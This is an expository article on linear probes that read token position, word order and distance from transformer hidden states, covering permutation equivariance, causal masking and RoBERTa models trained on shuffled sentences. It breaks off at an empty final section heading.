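# Linear Probes for Token Distance and Word Order in Language Models Trained on Scrambled or Unordered Text

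## What a linear probe is and how a transformer receives word order

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the internal vectors of a larger neural network to find out what information those vectors contain. They freeze the larger network first, so training the probe does not change the vectors. If a weighted sum of the numbers in a word's vector predicts whether the word is a noun, the vector contains that information in a form that is easy to extract. Word-order probes use the same method to predict a word's position in its sentence, which of two words comes first, or how far apart they are.

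A team led by Koustuv Sinha trained several copies of the language model RoBERTa on sentences whose words had been shuffled. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, then ran ordinary sentences through these models and fitted probes to the resulting vectors. With the word-shuffled model, a probe correctly judged which of two words came first in 65 to 72 percent of cases, where guessing gets about 50. Accuracy was 80 to 82 percent with the natural-order model, the same network trained on ordinary text. It was 50 to 53 percent with the no-position encoder, which was trained on ordinary text but without any signal for position. Shuffling the training text therefore removed some of the order information, while removing the position signal eliminated nearly all of it.

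### From text to hidden states

RoBERTa is a transformer, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation and that most language models have used since. A transformer processes text as tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several subword tokens ("unshuffled" might become "un", "shuff" and "led"). A table assigns each token a starting vector, which each layer of the network then recomputes in turn. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. It has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT, the Google model on which RoBERTa builds. When a word has several subword tokens, Ravishankar and colleagues average the tokens' hidden states to get one vector for the word.

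Tokens exchange information through attention. A layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with every token's key and divides by √d, where d is the dimension of the queries and keys. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of all the values. In matrix form, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Each layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel and then passes every token separately through the same small network.

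In that calculation, i and j are only labels, so reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them. This property is called permutation equivariance.

Two variants of the transformer matter for word order. In an encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, every token attends to the whole text. Training hides some tokens and adjusts the model to predict them from the words on both sides. In a decoder, such as GPT, a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Training adjusts the model to predict the next token. The causal mask, which encoders lack, is also a source of position information because it treats early and late tokens differently.

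### Where position comes in

The oldest way to give a transformer word order is the position embedding, a vector for each place in the sequence that the model adds to the token's vector at the input. Vaswani and colleagues computed theirs with a fixed formula that gives place p the sines and cosines of p at many frequencies, so some values change quickly from one place to the next and others very slowly. They also tried learning the vectors during training and got nearly identical results. BERT and RoBERTa use learned position embeddings, which, as Ravishankar and colleagues point out, are these encoders' only source of word order.

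Newer methods change the attention scores instead of the token vectors. ALiBi ("attention with linear biases") subtracts a penalty m·(i − j) from the score between token i and an earlier token j, with a different slope m for each head, so distant tokens count for less. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, lists BLOOM and MPT among the open models that use ALiBi. Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Position then affects their dot product only through the difference between the two angles, so a query and key at positions 7 and 3 have the same dot product as the same two vectors would at 17 and 13.

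*When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) describes rotary encoding as the current default. The inventory in *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026), which runs to August 2026, supports this for open models, with some exceptions. Kimi K3, for example, has no explicit position encoding and gets its sensitivity to order from a recurrent component. The developers of several closed models have not disclosed what they use.

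RoBERTa adds a position embedding to each token's vector, so a probe can find the token's position before the first layer. In a model with rotary encoding or ALiBi, the input vectors contain no position information, so any that a probe finds in later layers must come from attention. Because of this difference, RoBERTa results on shuffled text need to be tested on current decoders, though they may well hold there too.

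### The probe itself

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They took the vector h at some layer of an image classifier and predicted the image's class from softmax(Wh + b), training only the probe's matrix W and vector b and leaving the network unchanged. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network at once. Fitting such a probe is a convex problem, so the procedure can't get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, still define a linear probe as a classifier that computes Wh + b.

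Keeping the probe linear limits how much it can compute on its own. A larger probe may combine the model's activations in ways the model never does, which makes it hard to tell whether its accuracy reflects the model's representations or the probe's computation. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, instead predicted positions with a two-layer network, so their results don't show whether a linear probe could do the same.

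An order probe is a logistic regression. It takes the hidden states h_x and h_y of two words, joined end to end, and computes

p = σ(u·h_x + v·h_y + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where p is the predicted probability that x comes before y. Fitting means choosing u, v and b to minimise the average of −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)] over the training pairs, where t is 1 if x really does come first and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually add a penalty α‖w‖² on the squared size of all the weights, which discourages the probe from latching on to accidents of the training sample. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, use exactly this recipe to separate grammatical sentences from corrupted ones.

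Probes are usually scored by accuracy, the share of new pairs they get right, which means little without the chance level. For order, chance is 50 percent if the tester presents pairs in both directions equally often. If 80 percent of the pairs had the earlier word first, a probe that always chose the first word as the earlier one would score 80 percent without detecting any information about order. For this reason, Wang and colleagues avoid plain accuracy on their unbalanced test sets.

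A position probe is a regression because it predicts a number. Its estimate for a word is w·h + b, and ridge regression picks w and b to minimise the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ‖w‖². The probe's score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared deviations from the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average position scores 0. A bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

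Ravishankar and colleagues report an R² of 0.68 for the natural-order model, 0.60 for the word-shuffled model and 0.03 for the no-position encoder. They tested the probe on words absent from its training set, so it could not succeed by memorising that certain words tend to open sentences. If positions are spread evenly over a 30-word sentence, an R² of 0.60 means a typical error of about five and a half places, compared with almost nine for always guessing the average position. The probe can therefore estimate roughly where a word is, but not its exact place.

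### Position, order and distance

Being able to read a word's position with a probe doesn't show that the model represents how far apart words are. Language depends mostly on relative position, since a sentence means the same at the top of a page as in the middle. Yet *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad et al., 2022) found that models with learned position embeddings perform noticeably worse when a sentence starts at a position other than the first.

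Some of the links between the targets are plain algebra. Take the simplest possible hidden state, a single number equal to the word's place, so that h_i = i. For words at places 2 and 5, subtraction gives 5 − 2 = 3. The size of the result is the distance, and its sign gives the order. Real hidden states have hundreds of numbers, but the step carries over. If there are weights w and a constant b such that w·h_i + b = i at every place, then the constant cancels and

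w·(h_j − h_i) = j − i.

If a linear probe can read position exactly, another can read the signed distance between two words, and the sign of that distance gives their order. Perfect order accuracy does not show that a linear probe can read position, because any quantity that keeps rising along the sentence gives perfect order. For example, 2^i does so, where i is the word's position, but a straight line recovers position from it poorly. When a position probe is imperfect, its error alone does not determine how accurately it orders words. A probe with an error of five places will confuse neighbours but still correctly order words twenty places apart, so order accuracy depends a good deal on which pairs the tester samples.

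Linear distance, |i − j|, ignores which token comes first, and no linear function of the two joined vectors can compute it. Such a function has the form f(i, j) = u·h_i + v·h_j + c, so f(1,2) + f(2,1) and f(1,1) + f(2,2) both equal u·h_1 + u·h_2 + v·h_1 + v·h_2 + 2c. But the true distances add up to 1 + 1 = 2 in the first case and 0 + 0 = 0 in the second.

The argument still holds if we leave out pairs that match a word with itself. By the same cancellation, f(1,3) + f(4,2) must equal f(1,2) + f(4,3), but the true distances sum to 4 on the left and 2 on the right. The argument does require pairs in both directions. If the experimenter always puts the earlier word first, |i − j| is just j − i, which a linear probe can compute, but only because the experimenter has supplied the order.

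The shortfall is large, too. In a long sentence of n words, with both places drawn evenly and independently, linear distance has a variance of about n²/18. A word's own place predicts a little of that, since words near the ends are farther from the rest on average, and this accounts for n²/180 per word. Even with perfect position information, then, a linear probe tops out at an R² of about 0.2. (Mixing sentences of different lengths can raise the figure, because long sentences contain longer distances.)

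Wang and Chen (2020) met this limit in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* They tried to predict |i − j| from pairs of position embeddings by linear regression, found it too hard, and switched to predicting order. The regression would have failed with any embeddings, but they suspected that the relation between the embeddings was not completely linear.

In their other results, linear regression recovered position from the sinusoidal embeddings with an average error of 0.0, yet the order probe still got 5 percent of pairs wrong. For GPT-2's learned embeddings, the position error was about one place, and the order probe got under 2 percent of pairs wrong. The algebra guarantees that good weights exist for the sinusoidal case, but a particular fit on a particular sample may not find them, so a poor probe score is weak evidence that the information is missing.

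*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) fits a matrix B so that ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² matches the distance between two words in a syntax tree. The same expression can target unsigned linear distance, the number of places between two words in the sentence. With a single position coordinate, it gives 1, 4 and 9 for words one, two and three places apart, instead of 1, 2 and 3. It gives the correct distances if each word is one unit from the previous word in a new perpendicular direction. The first four words could be at (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), for example. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) proves that any tree with n nodes can be embedded this way in n − 1 dimensions, and a sentence treated as a chain of words is such a tree. An exact fit for 30 words therefore takes 29 perpendicular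 directions, while position alone needs one.

### Decodable, learned, used

A good probe score shows that a property is decodable, meaning that a simple function of the hidden states predicts it on new examples. But a probe can also score well by memorising word identities, so researchers run control tasks with random labels to catch this.

A probe's success doesn't show that training put the information there. Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits and found that the probes' error fell from 8 percent at the input to 2 percent in the later layers, even though the weights were random. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, cites several language studies with similar results and argues for comparing every probe score with such a baseline. This is especially important for word order because an untrained RoBERTa already adds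 a different random vector at each position, so some position information is present before training. The natural comparison for the word-shuffled model's 65 to 72 percent is therefore an untrained copy with its position embeddings in place. Results from the no-position encoder show that the embeddings matter, but not whether training added position information.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. As Belinkov stresses, the probe is trained separately from the model, and nothing in the procedure links the information it finds to the model's predictions. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats the caution and describes the standard remedy, which is to find the direction a probe relies on, delete it from the hidden states, and measure how much the model's performance drops. Performance might not drop at all, even if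 every layer encodes word order.

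## Position information the architecture supplies before training

Some of the position information a probe finds in a trained model may have been there before training, because most architectures already treat early and late tokens differently. The exception is an encoder without position embeddings, whose architecture provably supplies no position information.

### Encoders without position embeddings

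In the sentence "dogs chase cats", a single attention head compares the query of "dogs" with the keys of "dogs", "chase" and "cats". If the three scores, after division by √d, are 0, 0.69 and 0, softmax exponentiates them to 1, 2 and 1 and divides by their sum, which gives weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the three values are the single numbers 4, 8 and 0, the output for "dogs" is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5.

Reversing the sentence to "cats chase dogs" doesn't change any word's query, key or value, because these depend only on that word's own vector. The head therefore computes the same three scores for "dogs" in a different order, and the output is again 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. The other two words also keep their outputs, so reversing the sentence only reverses the order of the outputs.

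The general proof, which *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) sets out in matrix form, takes one line. Let P be a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column, so that PX is the input X with its rows reordered. The queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV. Because PᵀP is the identity matrix,

softmax(PQKᵀPᵀ/√d)PV = P softmax(QKᵀ/√d)PᵀPV = P softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

The first step is allowed because softmax works on each row separately, and reordering the scores in a row only reorders the weights.

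The other operations in a layer act on one token at a time, so they can't introduce any dependence on place. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023) proves the property for a whole encoder block. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, and Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, uses this to extend the result by induction to a network of any depth. (The theorem is stated for any transformer without a positional signal. It holds only if the causal mask counts as such a signal.)

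In "the dog chased the cat", swapping the two copies of "the" leaves the sentence unchanged, but equivariance requires their hidden states to swap. The two hidden states must therefore be equal at every layer, so a probe cannot tell the copies apart. An order probe that receives this pair in both directions gives the same answer twice and is right once. A position probe gives the same estimate for places 1 and 4. The best such estimate is 2.5, which is off by 1.5 places for each word.

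Different words have different hidden states, but "dogs" has the same hidden state in "dogs chase cats" as in "cats chase dogs". A probe that puts "dogs" first is therefore right about one sentence and wrong about the other. On test sentences shuffled so that every word order is equally likely, no probe of any size could beat 50 percent accuracy.

Ordinary sentences are not shuffled, so a probe can predict word order somewhat better than chance from the words alone. "However" often opens a sentence, and Cirrincione notes that different places in English sentences tend to attract different kinds of words. The other words in a sentence also help a model guess the order. Given "dog", "bone" and "ate" in no order, it can guess that "dog" comes before "bone", because dogs eat bones. A probe can learn these regularities from the hidden states, but they only reflect the usual order of English, so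 its predictions will be wrong whenever a sentence departs from that order.

The correct probe result for the no-position encoder is therefore known in advance, which is rare in probing. The order probe should score close to 50 percent, as it did for Ravishankar and colleagues, and any accuracy above that comes from word identity and sentence contents.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, prove that a transformer with weights chosen for the purpose can use this rounding to recover the order of all tokens from the third onwards, provided that no token repeats. The first two stay interchangeable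 because a + b and b + a round to the same number. In an ordinary model, though, the rounding errors are tiny compared with the differences between words, so a probe is unlikely to detect them.

### Encoders with untrained position embeddings

Position embeddings break the symmetry between positions at the input, even when they are random, as in an untrained RoBERTa. Thirty random vectors of 768 numbers are almost certainly linearly independent, so some weights w and constant b satisfy w·p_i + b = i for all thirty positions, where p_i is the vector for position i. The only obstacle for a linear probe is that the model adds each word's own vector to p_i.

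If word vectors and position embeddings have the same spread, the smallest suitable w turns the word vectors into an error with a variance of about Σ(i − 15.5)²/(768 − 30) = 2,247.5/738, or roughly 3. The typical error is then under two places, and R² is about 0.96. A linear probe with plenty of training data could therefore recover position very well from the input of an untrained network, so the trained natural-order model's R² of 0.68 does not by itself show that training added position information.

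### How the causal mask breaks the symmetry

A decoder can distinguish positions without position embeddings. In "dogs chase cats" under a causal mask, "dogs" attends only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 and its output is 4. In "cats chase dogs", "dogs" attends to all three words, and its output is 5 as before. The proof of equivariance fails because reordering the words does not reorder the mask. Tsai, Bai and colleagues first stated the result formally in *Transformer Dissection* (2019), after earlier discussions of order in attention had omitted the mask. According to the tutorial *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), the mask "implicitly injects positional information".

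However, the mask can supply position information only when the input tokens differ. In "dogs dogs dogs", the first word's output is 4, the second's is the average of two 4s, and the third's is the average of three 4s, so all three are 4. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi et al., 2025) proves that a decoder without position encodings, given identical input tokens, produces the same output at every place, whatever its weights.

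### Counting from a marked first token

The simplest useful difference is a special token that opens every text. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, use one to show that a single layer of a no-position decoder can compute exact positions. They choose the weights by hand:

- The first number in every token's vector is 1. The second is 1 for the start token and 0 for all others. The third is 0 and will hold the result.
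- The keys read only the first number, so all keys are equal. Whatever the query is, all scores are equal too, and the token at place t gives each of the t tokens it can see a weight of 1/t.
- The values read only the second number, so the start token contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0.

The output at place t is therefore 1/t, counting the start token as place 1. The first four places get 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, and places 100 and 101 get 0.0100 and 0.0099. The layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, then turns 1/t into t. It can do this exactly for any fixed number of places by joining the points (1/t, t) with straight lines.

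A linear probe for position would do much worse before this last step than after it. The number 1/t falls steadily along the text, which is enough for perfect order accuracy, but a position probe has to fit a straight line to a curve. The best linear fit from 1/t to t has an R² of only 0.42 over positions 1 to 30, and 0.09 over positions 1 to 512. After the feed-forward network, R² is 1.

With t available, the next layer can compute distances. Kazemnejad and colleagues give the query at place t the numbers 1 and −t, and the key at place i the numbers i and 1. Their dot product adds 1·i + (−t)·1 = i − t to the attention score. A token at place 7 that looks back at place 3 gets −4, as it would from ALiBi with a slope of 1. This signed distance is in the attention score, so a probe of hidden states would not find it directly, although the hidden states contain the two positions needed to compute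 it.

These results show only that suitable weights exist. Huang, Yang and colleagues add in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) that a 1/t signal is weaker than the one position embeddings can provide. This is consistent with how little the signal changes between positions 100 and 101.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, go further and doubt that the causal mask imitates a position encoding at all. They trained two-layer networks to find a matching item among eight, with the match always in first or last place. With a causal mask and no position encoding, the networks learned to favour the first place but not the last, while with sinusoidal or rotary encoding they learned both. This was a hard test for the counting construction because the networks lacked the start token and the feed-forward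 step inside the layer that it needs. The experiment shows that the mask doesn't automatically provide a full position encoding, but leaves open what a complete decoder could learn.

In Wu and colleagues' account, the causal mask favours early tokens, more strongly with each layer. With even attention, the third token takes a third of its content from the first token after one layer. The share rises to 61 percent after two layers, because the second token has also absorbed some of the first, and to 79 percent after three. Wu and colleagues prove that it approaches 100 percent for every token as layers are added. In that limit, all tokens would look alike and position information would be lost again. However, their model omits the residual connection. Real transformers add each layer's input to its output, so their tokens keep more of their own content.

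### Shrinking variance in an untrained decoder

The counting construction relies on chosen weights, but *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports a position signal in a decoder with random weights and no position embeddings. The signal is in the variance of the attention output, meaning how widely its numbers spread around zero. Later tokens average over more vectors, and an average of many independent vectors is smaller than an average of few, so the variance falls at later positions.

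The derivation needs one fact about random matrices. If a matrix has independent entries with mean 0 and variance σ², and it multiplies a vector of d numbers with variance s, each number in the result is a sum of d products and has variance dσ²s. In the decoder of Chi and colleagues, the calculation at place m then goes as follows:

1. Normalisation rescales each input vector so that its numbers have variance 1.
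2. The value matrix raises or lowers this to dσ².
3. Attention averages the values of the m visible tokens with nearly equal weights, which divides the variance by m and gives dσ²/m.
4. The output matrix multiplies by dσ² once more, so the result is d²σ⁴/m.

Step 3 depends on the attention scores being close to zero. With H heads, their variance is d²σ⁴/H. For the standard GPT settings of d = 768, σ = 0.02 and 12 heads, the variance is 0.0079, so a typical score is within 0.09 of zero and the weights are almost even. With the same settings, d²σ⁴ is 0.0944, and the output variance is as follows.

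| Place m | Variance of the attention output | Drop to the next place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0944 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.00944 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.000944 | 1% |
| 511 | 0.000185 | 0.2% |

Late places are hard to tell apart because the drop in variance from one place to the next becomes smaller than the noise. A probe receives only one vector per token and has to estimate the variance from its 768 numbers. Even if these numbers were independent, the estimates of the variance and of the place m would typically be off by 5 percent. That is an error of half a place at place 10 and 25 places at place 500.

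The residual connection weakens the position signal further by adding the token's own vector, with variance σ² = 0.0004, to the attention output. Beyond place 236, the token's own vector is the larger of the two. The next normalisation rescales every vector to the same overall variance, but Chi and colleagues show that the signal survives in the individual dimensions. The attention output dominates in an early token's vector and the token's own content dominates in a late one, and the random weights give these two a different balance in each dimension.

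To check this, they froze a randomly initialised 12-layer decoder and gave it sequences of 512 random vectors instead of words, so neither training nor content could reveal position. A probe that always guesses the middle position has an average error of 128 positions. Their probe did better, and its error fell at later layers. This is the most direct evidence that the architecture supplies position information by itself.

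The experiment's probe had two layers with a nonlinear step between them (a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero), so its result is not evidence that a linear probe could read the position information. With random inputs, the attention output averages to zero at every position, and only its variance changes. A linear probe computes w·h + b, which therefore averages to b at every position. It can't use the variance, because a vector and its negative have the same variance but push a linear prediction in opposite directions. Nonlinear steps in later layers might turn some of the signal into a form that a linear probe could read, but the experiment doesn't settle whether they do.

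Position is easier for a linear probe to detect when the input is real text with a fixed start token. An untrained decoder spreads its attention almost evenly, so at place m the start token contributes about 1/m of its value to the output, as in the counting construction but with random weights. This contribution always points in the same direction, so a linear probe can detect it despite the noise from the other tokens. Chi and colleagues used random vectors, which include no fixed start token, so their results may understate what a linear probe would find in an untrained decoder that reads words.

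The formula also works for encoders, where each token averages over all L tokens, so the variance is d²σ⁴/L at every position and carries no position information. The formula is less reliable when tokens repeat, as they often do in real text, because averaging identical vectors doesn't shrink them. Chi and colleagues therefore examined a decoder trained on web text. Its lowest layer still had nearly even attention and a variance that fell with position, but higher layers departed from the prediction.

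Gelberg and colleagues prove that when the starting vectors are small and similar, as they are at initialisation, a decoder without positional encodings spreads its attention almost evenly in every layer, and training can change this only slowly at first. An untrained decoder therefore contains position information that barely affects its attention.

### Nearby hidden states are more alike

The growing average also makes the hidden states of nearby tokens more similar than those of distant ones. The hidden states at positions 4 and 5 average over almost the same tokens, while those at positions 4 and 40 have little in common. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, argue that a decoder could reconstruct positions from this pattern of similarity.

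If attention is exactly even, the output at place m is a_m, the average of the first m values. If those values are also perpendicular vectors of length 1, as random vectors with many entries roughly are, then for m < n the dot product of a_m and a_n is 1/n. Their lengths are 1/√m and 1/√n, so their cosine similarity is √(m/n). This is 0.89 for places 4 and 5, 0.82 for places 4 and 6, and 0.32 for places 4 and 40.

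The squared distance between the two averages is 1/m − 1/n. These squared distances add up along the text, as a structural probe requires of a chain of words, but the value for neighboring positions shrinks quickly, from 0.5 between positions 1 and 2 to 0.009 between positions 10 and 11. An untrained decoder therefore already contains a distorted version of linear distance.

Zuo and colleagues measured the pattern by counting how often a token's hidden state is more similar to the nearer of two earlier ones. The score is 1 if this always happens and about 0.5 if the similarities are random. They trained six-layer no-position decoders on four tasks with short strings: adding numbers, reversing a string of digits, finding where a digit first occurs, and identifying how a list was reordered. For the reversal task, the untrained network scored 0.49 on its token embeddings, 0.97 after the first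 layer and 0.99 after the last. After training, the last layer scored 0.83.

They then scored variance in the same way, to see how consistently it falls along the string. These results are for the last layer.

| Task | Similarity, untrained | Similarity, trained | Variance, untrained | Variance, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Reversal | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
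| Finding a digit | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Reordering | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

Both signals are nearly perfect before training and weaker after it, so training did not create them. In three of the four tasks, variance is nearly useless or only slightly better after training, although the trained networks got more than 90 percent of test answers right. Zuo and colleagues conclude that variance alone can't explain how these networks keep track of position, and they don't think similarity fully explains it either.

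The pattern also depends on how the weights are initialized. Raising σ from 0.02 to 0.2 lowered the untrained network's first-layer score from 0.97 to 0.55. The formula for attention scores suggests that this happens because attention concentrates on a few tokens instead of spreading evenly. The variance of the scores is proportional to σ⁴, so a tenfold increase in σ multiplies it by 10,000.

Zuo and colleagues also trained four-layer nonlinear probes to predict position. They gave the probe the output vector, its variance, or its similarity to the output vector at the last position. The training strings contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test strings only 0 to 4, so memorising digits didn't help. Similarity worked best in almost every layer. In untrained decoders, the output vectors worked worst, and they conclude that an untrained decoder contains no absolute position information.

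That conclusion seems too strong, and it conflicts with the random-decoder probe of Chi and colleagues. Variance is computed from the vector, so the vector must contain any position information that the variance does. A probe that does better with the variance alone has failed to extract that information from the vector. The two training sets may explain the difference in results. Chi and colleagues trained on 5,000 batches of fresh random vectors, which pushes a probe towards a general property such as variance, while a probe trained on five digits can learn features specific to those digits and then fail on new ones.

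The success of similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks. All strings had 32 tokens, and with even attention the similarity to the last vector is √(m/32), which carries the same information as the absolute position m. The experimenters also computed the similarity from two vectors, which no linear probe could do, because a dot product multiplies the numbers in one vector by those in the other.

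### Limits on long texts

Formal language theory also describes what a no-position decoder can recover, in terms of which yes-or-no questions an architecture can answer about texts of any length. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) surveys these results. Without a mask or position embeddings, the answer can depend only on how often each token occurs, as permutation equivariance implies. With a causal mask and a simplified attention that picks a single token, transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the patterns that a regular expression can describe with concatenation, union and complement but without its repetition operator.

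In *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) prove that ordinary softmax attention also can't recognize anything beyond the star-free languages if its arithmetic has a fixed number of bits and runs from left to right. More layers, more heads or longer vectors don't help. This limit doesn't rule out detecting the order of two tokens, because "an *a* comes somewhere before a *b*" is a star-free pattern. But "the text has an even number of tokens" isn't star-free, so no such decoder can track whether a token's position is odd or even throughout an arbitrarily long text, and a probe can't recover that information from the hidden states.

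This result depends on the fixed number of bits. Lin and Barcelo describe masked models with averaging attention and unlimited precision that can compare counts, such as whether a text has more *a*s than *b*s, which no star-free pattern can do. These limits don't matter for a sentence of 30 words, where a network can treat each place as a separate case, but they begin to matter at ordinary lengths. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits. If a decoder stored 1/t as a single number in this format, some neighbouring places would round to the same value once t passed about 200, and no probe could use that number to tell them apart.

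## Reading word order from models trained on shuffled sentences

An encoder with position embeddings can distinguish positions before any training, but it has to see English text to learn that "the" comes before "dog". The word-shuffled model was trained on a huge number of English words, with almost no information about their normal order. If a probe can still recover word order from its hidden states, the model may have learned something about normal English order from scrambled text, or the probe may be reading the position embeddings, in which case it would work just as well on nonsense text.

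### Building the shuffled models

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked how much of RoBERTa's success comes from learning which words occur together and how much from learning grammar. They trained each model three times, from different random starts, using the base RoBERTa architecture (12 layers, 12 attention heads and 125 million parameters) and 16 gigabytes of text from the Toronto Books Corpus and English Wikipedia. The models differ only in the text or in whether they have position embeddings.

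For the word-shuffled model, they shuffled the words of each sentence and kept the result only if no word was still in its original place. "Dogs chase cats" can become "chase cats dogs" or "cats dogs chase", but not "cats chase dogs", because "chase" would stay second. Each sentence appears in a single shuffled version, so the corpus keeps its size. (The paper gives the number of permitted orders for N words as (N − 1)!, which is too low beyond three words. Four words have nine such orders, not six, and the general figure is about N!/e, or 37 percent of all orders.)

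This rule preserves a little information about the original order. A word that starts at place i is equally likely to move to any of the other N − 1 places, which gives a correlation of −1/(N − 1) between its old and new places. In a 20-word sentence the correlation is about −0.05, too weak to matter for the probes.

The random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, is a bigger worry. Sinha and colleagues used the same seed for every sentence, so two sentences of equal length get the same rearrangement, apart from some with repeated words, which need extra shuffles. For example, if five-word sentences always come out in the order 3-5-1-2-4, "the dog chased a cat" becomes "chased cat the dog a". In principle, a model that learned the rearrangement for each sentence length could undo it and recover the whole original order.

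*Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) uses such a code on purpose. It draws one rearrangement for each sentence length from 1 to 80 words and applies it to every sentence of that length. A single parameter sets how close the new order is to the original, while the amount of information in the text stays nearly constant.

Sinha and colleagues saw the risk and trained another word-shuffled model with varied seeds. (Their text describes a different seed for every sentence, but the results caption describes a different seed for each large section of the corpus.) The two models scored within half a point of each other on six of eight language tasks, and the new model did better on the other two, so the fixed seed doesn't seem to have helped the original model.

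The models' own predictions support this. Sinha and colleagues hid each word of a test sentence in turn and measured pseudo-perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The natural-order model scored 2.1 on ordinary text, while the word-shuffled model scored 104 on text shuffled by the same function as its training data. A model that had learned to reverse the shuffling should have scored much closer to 2.1.

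They trained several other models for comparison:

- **N-gram-shuffled models** learned from text in which short runs of words stay together. For runs of four, the procedure might join "cat sat on the" in "the cat sat on the mat" into one unit and then shuffle the three remaining units into "mat the cat sat on the". There are three of these models, for runs of two, three and four words.
- **The corpus-resampled model** learned from sentences whose words Sinha and colleagues had replaced with random draws from the whole corpus, weighted by frequency. They treated names such as "New York" as single units. The text keeps the frequency of each word but contains nothing about which words belong together.

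The language tasks also used the no-position encoder and a RoBERTa with random weights as baselines. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) points out that all the models are English only, and English relies on word order more than many languages do.

### The order and position probes

Ravishankar and colleagues tested three of these models (natural-order, word-shuffled and no-position) with two tests adapted from ones Wang and Chen had designed for position embeddings. Their sentences came from GUM, an English corpus with annotated syntax, and they left out sentences longer than 30 tokens to make the task easier to learn. They used only the hidden states after the final layer.

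They trained the order probe on 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 word pairs, tested it on 2,000 more, and averaged the results of three runs. They also held out two randomly chosen positions, such as 7 and 19. The probe presumably was not trained on words at either position, so the test would show whether it could generalize to new positions.

For the position probe, they used six-fold cross-validation on the same data and made sure that no word in the test fold appeared in the training folds.

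| Model | Order accuracy, 2,000 pairs | 5,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs | Position R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-order | 81.50 | 81.74 | 80.40 | 0.68 |
| Word-shuffled | 65.96 | 64.98 | 71.82 | 0.60 |
| No-position | 50.41 | 53.35 | 50.22 | 0.03 |

Ravishankar and colleagues conclude that a simple linear model achieves "almost perfect extrapolation to unseen positions" and that it does not appear to matter whether the model trained on natural or shuffled text. Neither conclusion fits the table very well. The order probe gets nearly one pair in five wrong with the natural-order model and between 28 and 35 percent wrong with the word-shuffled model, a gap of 9 to 17 points.

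A useful baseline for these scores is a probe given the exact position of one of the two words and no information about the other. It predicts that the other word comes later if the known word is in the first half of the sentence, and earlier if it is in the second half. In a 30-word sentence, the word at position i has i − 1 words before it and 30 − i after it, so the prediction is right with probability max(i − 1, 30 − i)/29. This averages 22/29, or 76 percent, over all positions. The natural-order model's scores are a little above this baseline, and the word-shuffled model's are below it at every training size.

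The figures are also noisy. With 2,000 test pairs, chance alone shifts an accuracy by about one point, but the no-position encoder's score rises by three points and falls back, and the word-shuffled model's drops by one point and then rises by seven. This is probably partly because the held-out places changed from run to run, and some places are harder than others. Ravishankar and colleagues don't report the spread across their three runs, so differences of two or three points mean little. The gap between the natural-order and word-shuffled models is probably too large to be explained by this noise.

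### Do the order and position scores agree?

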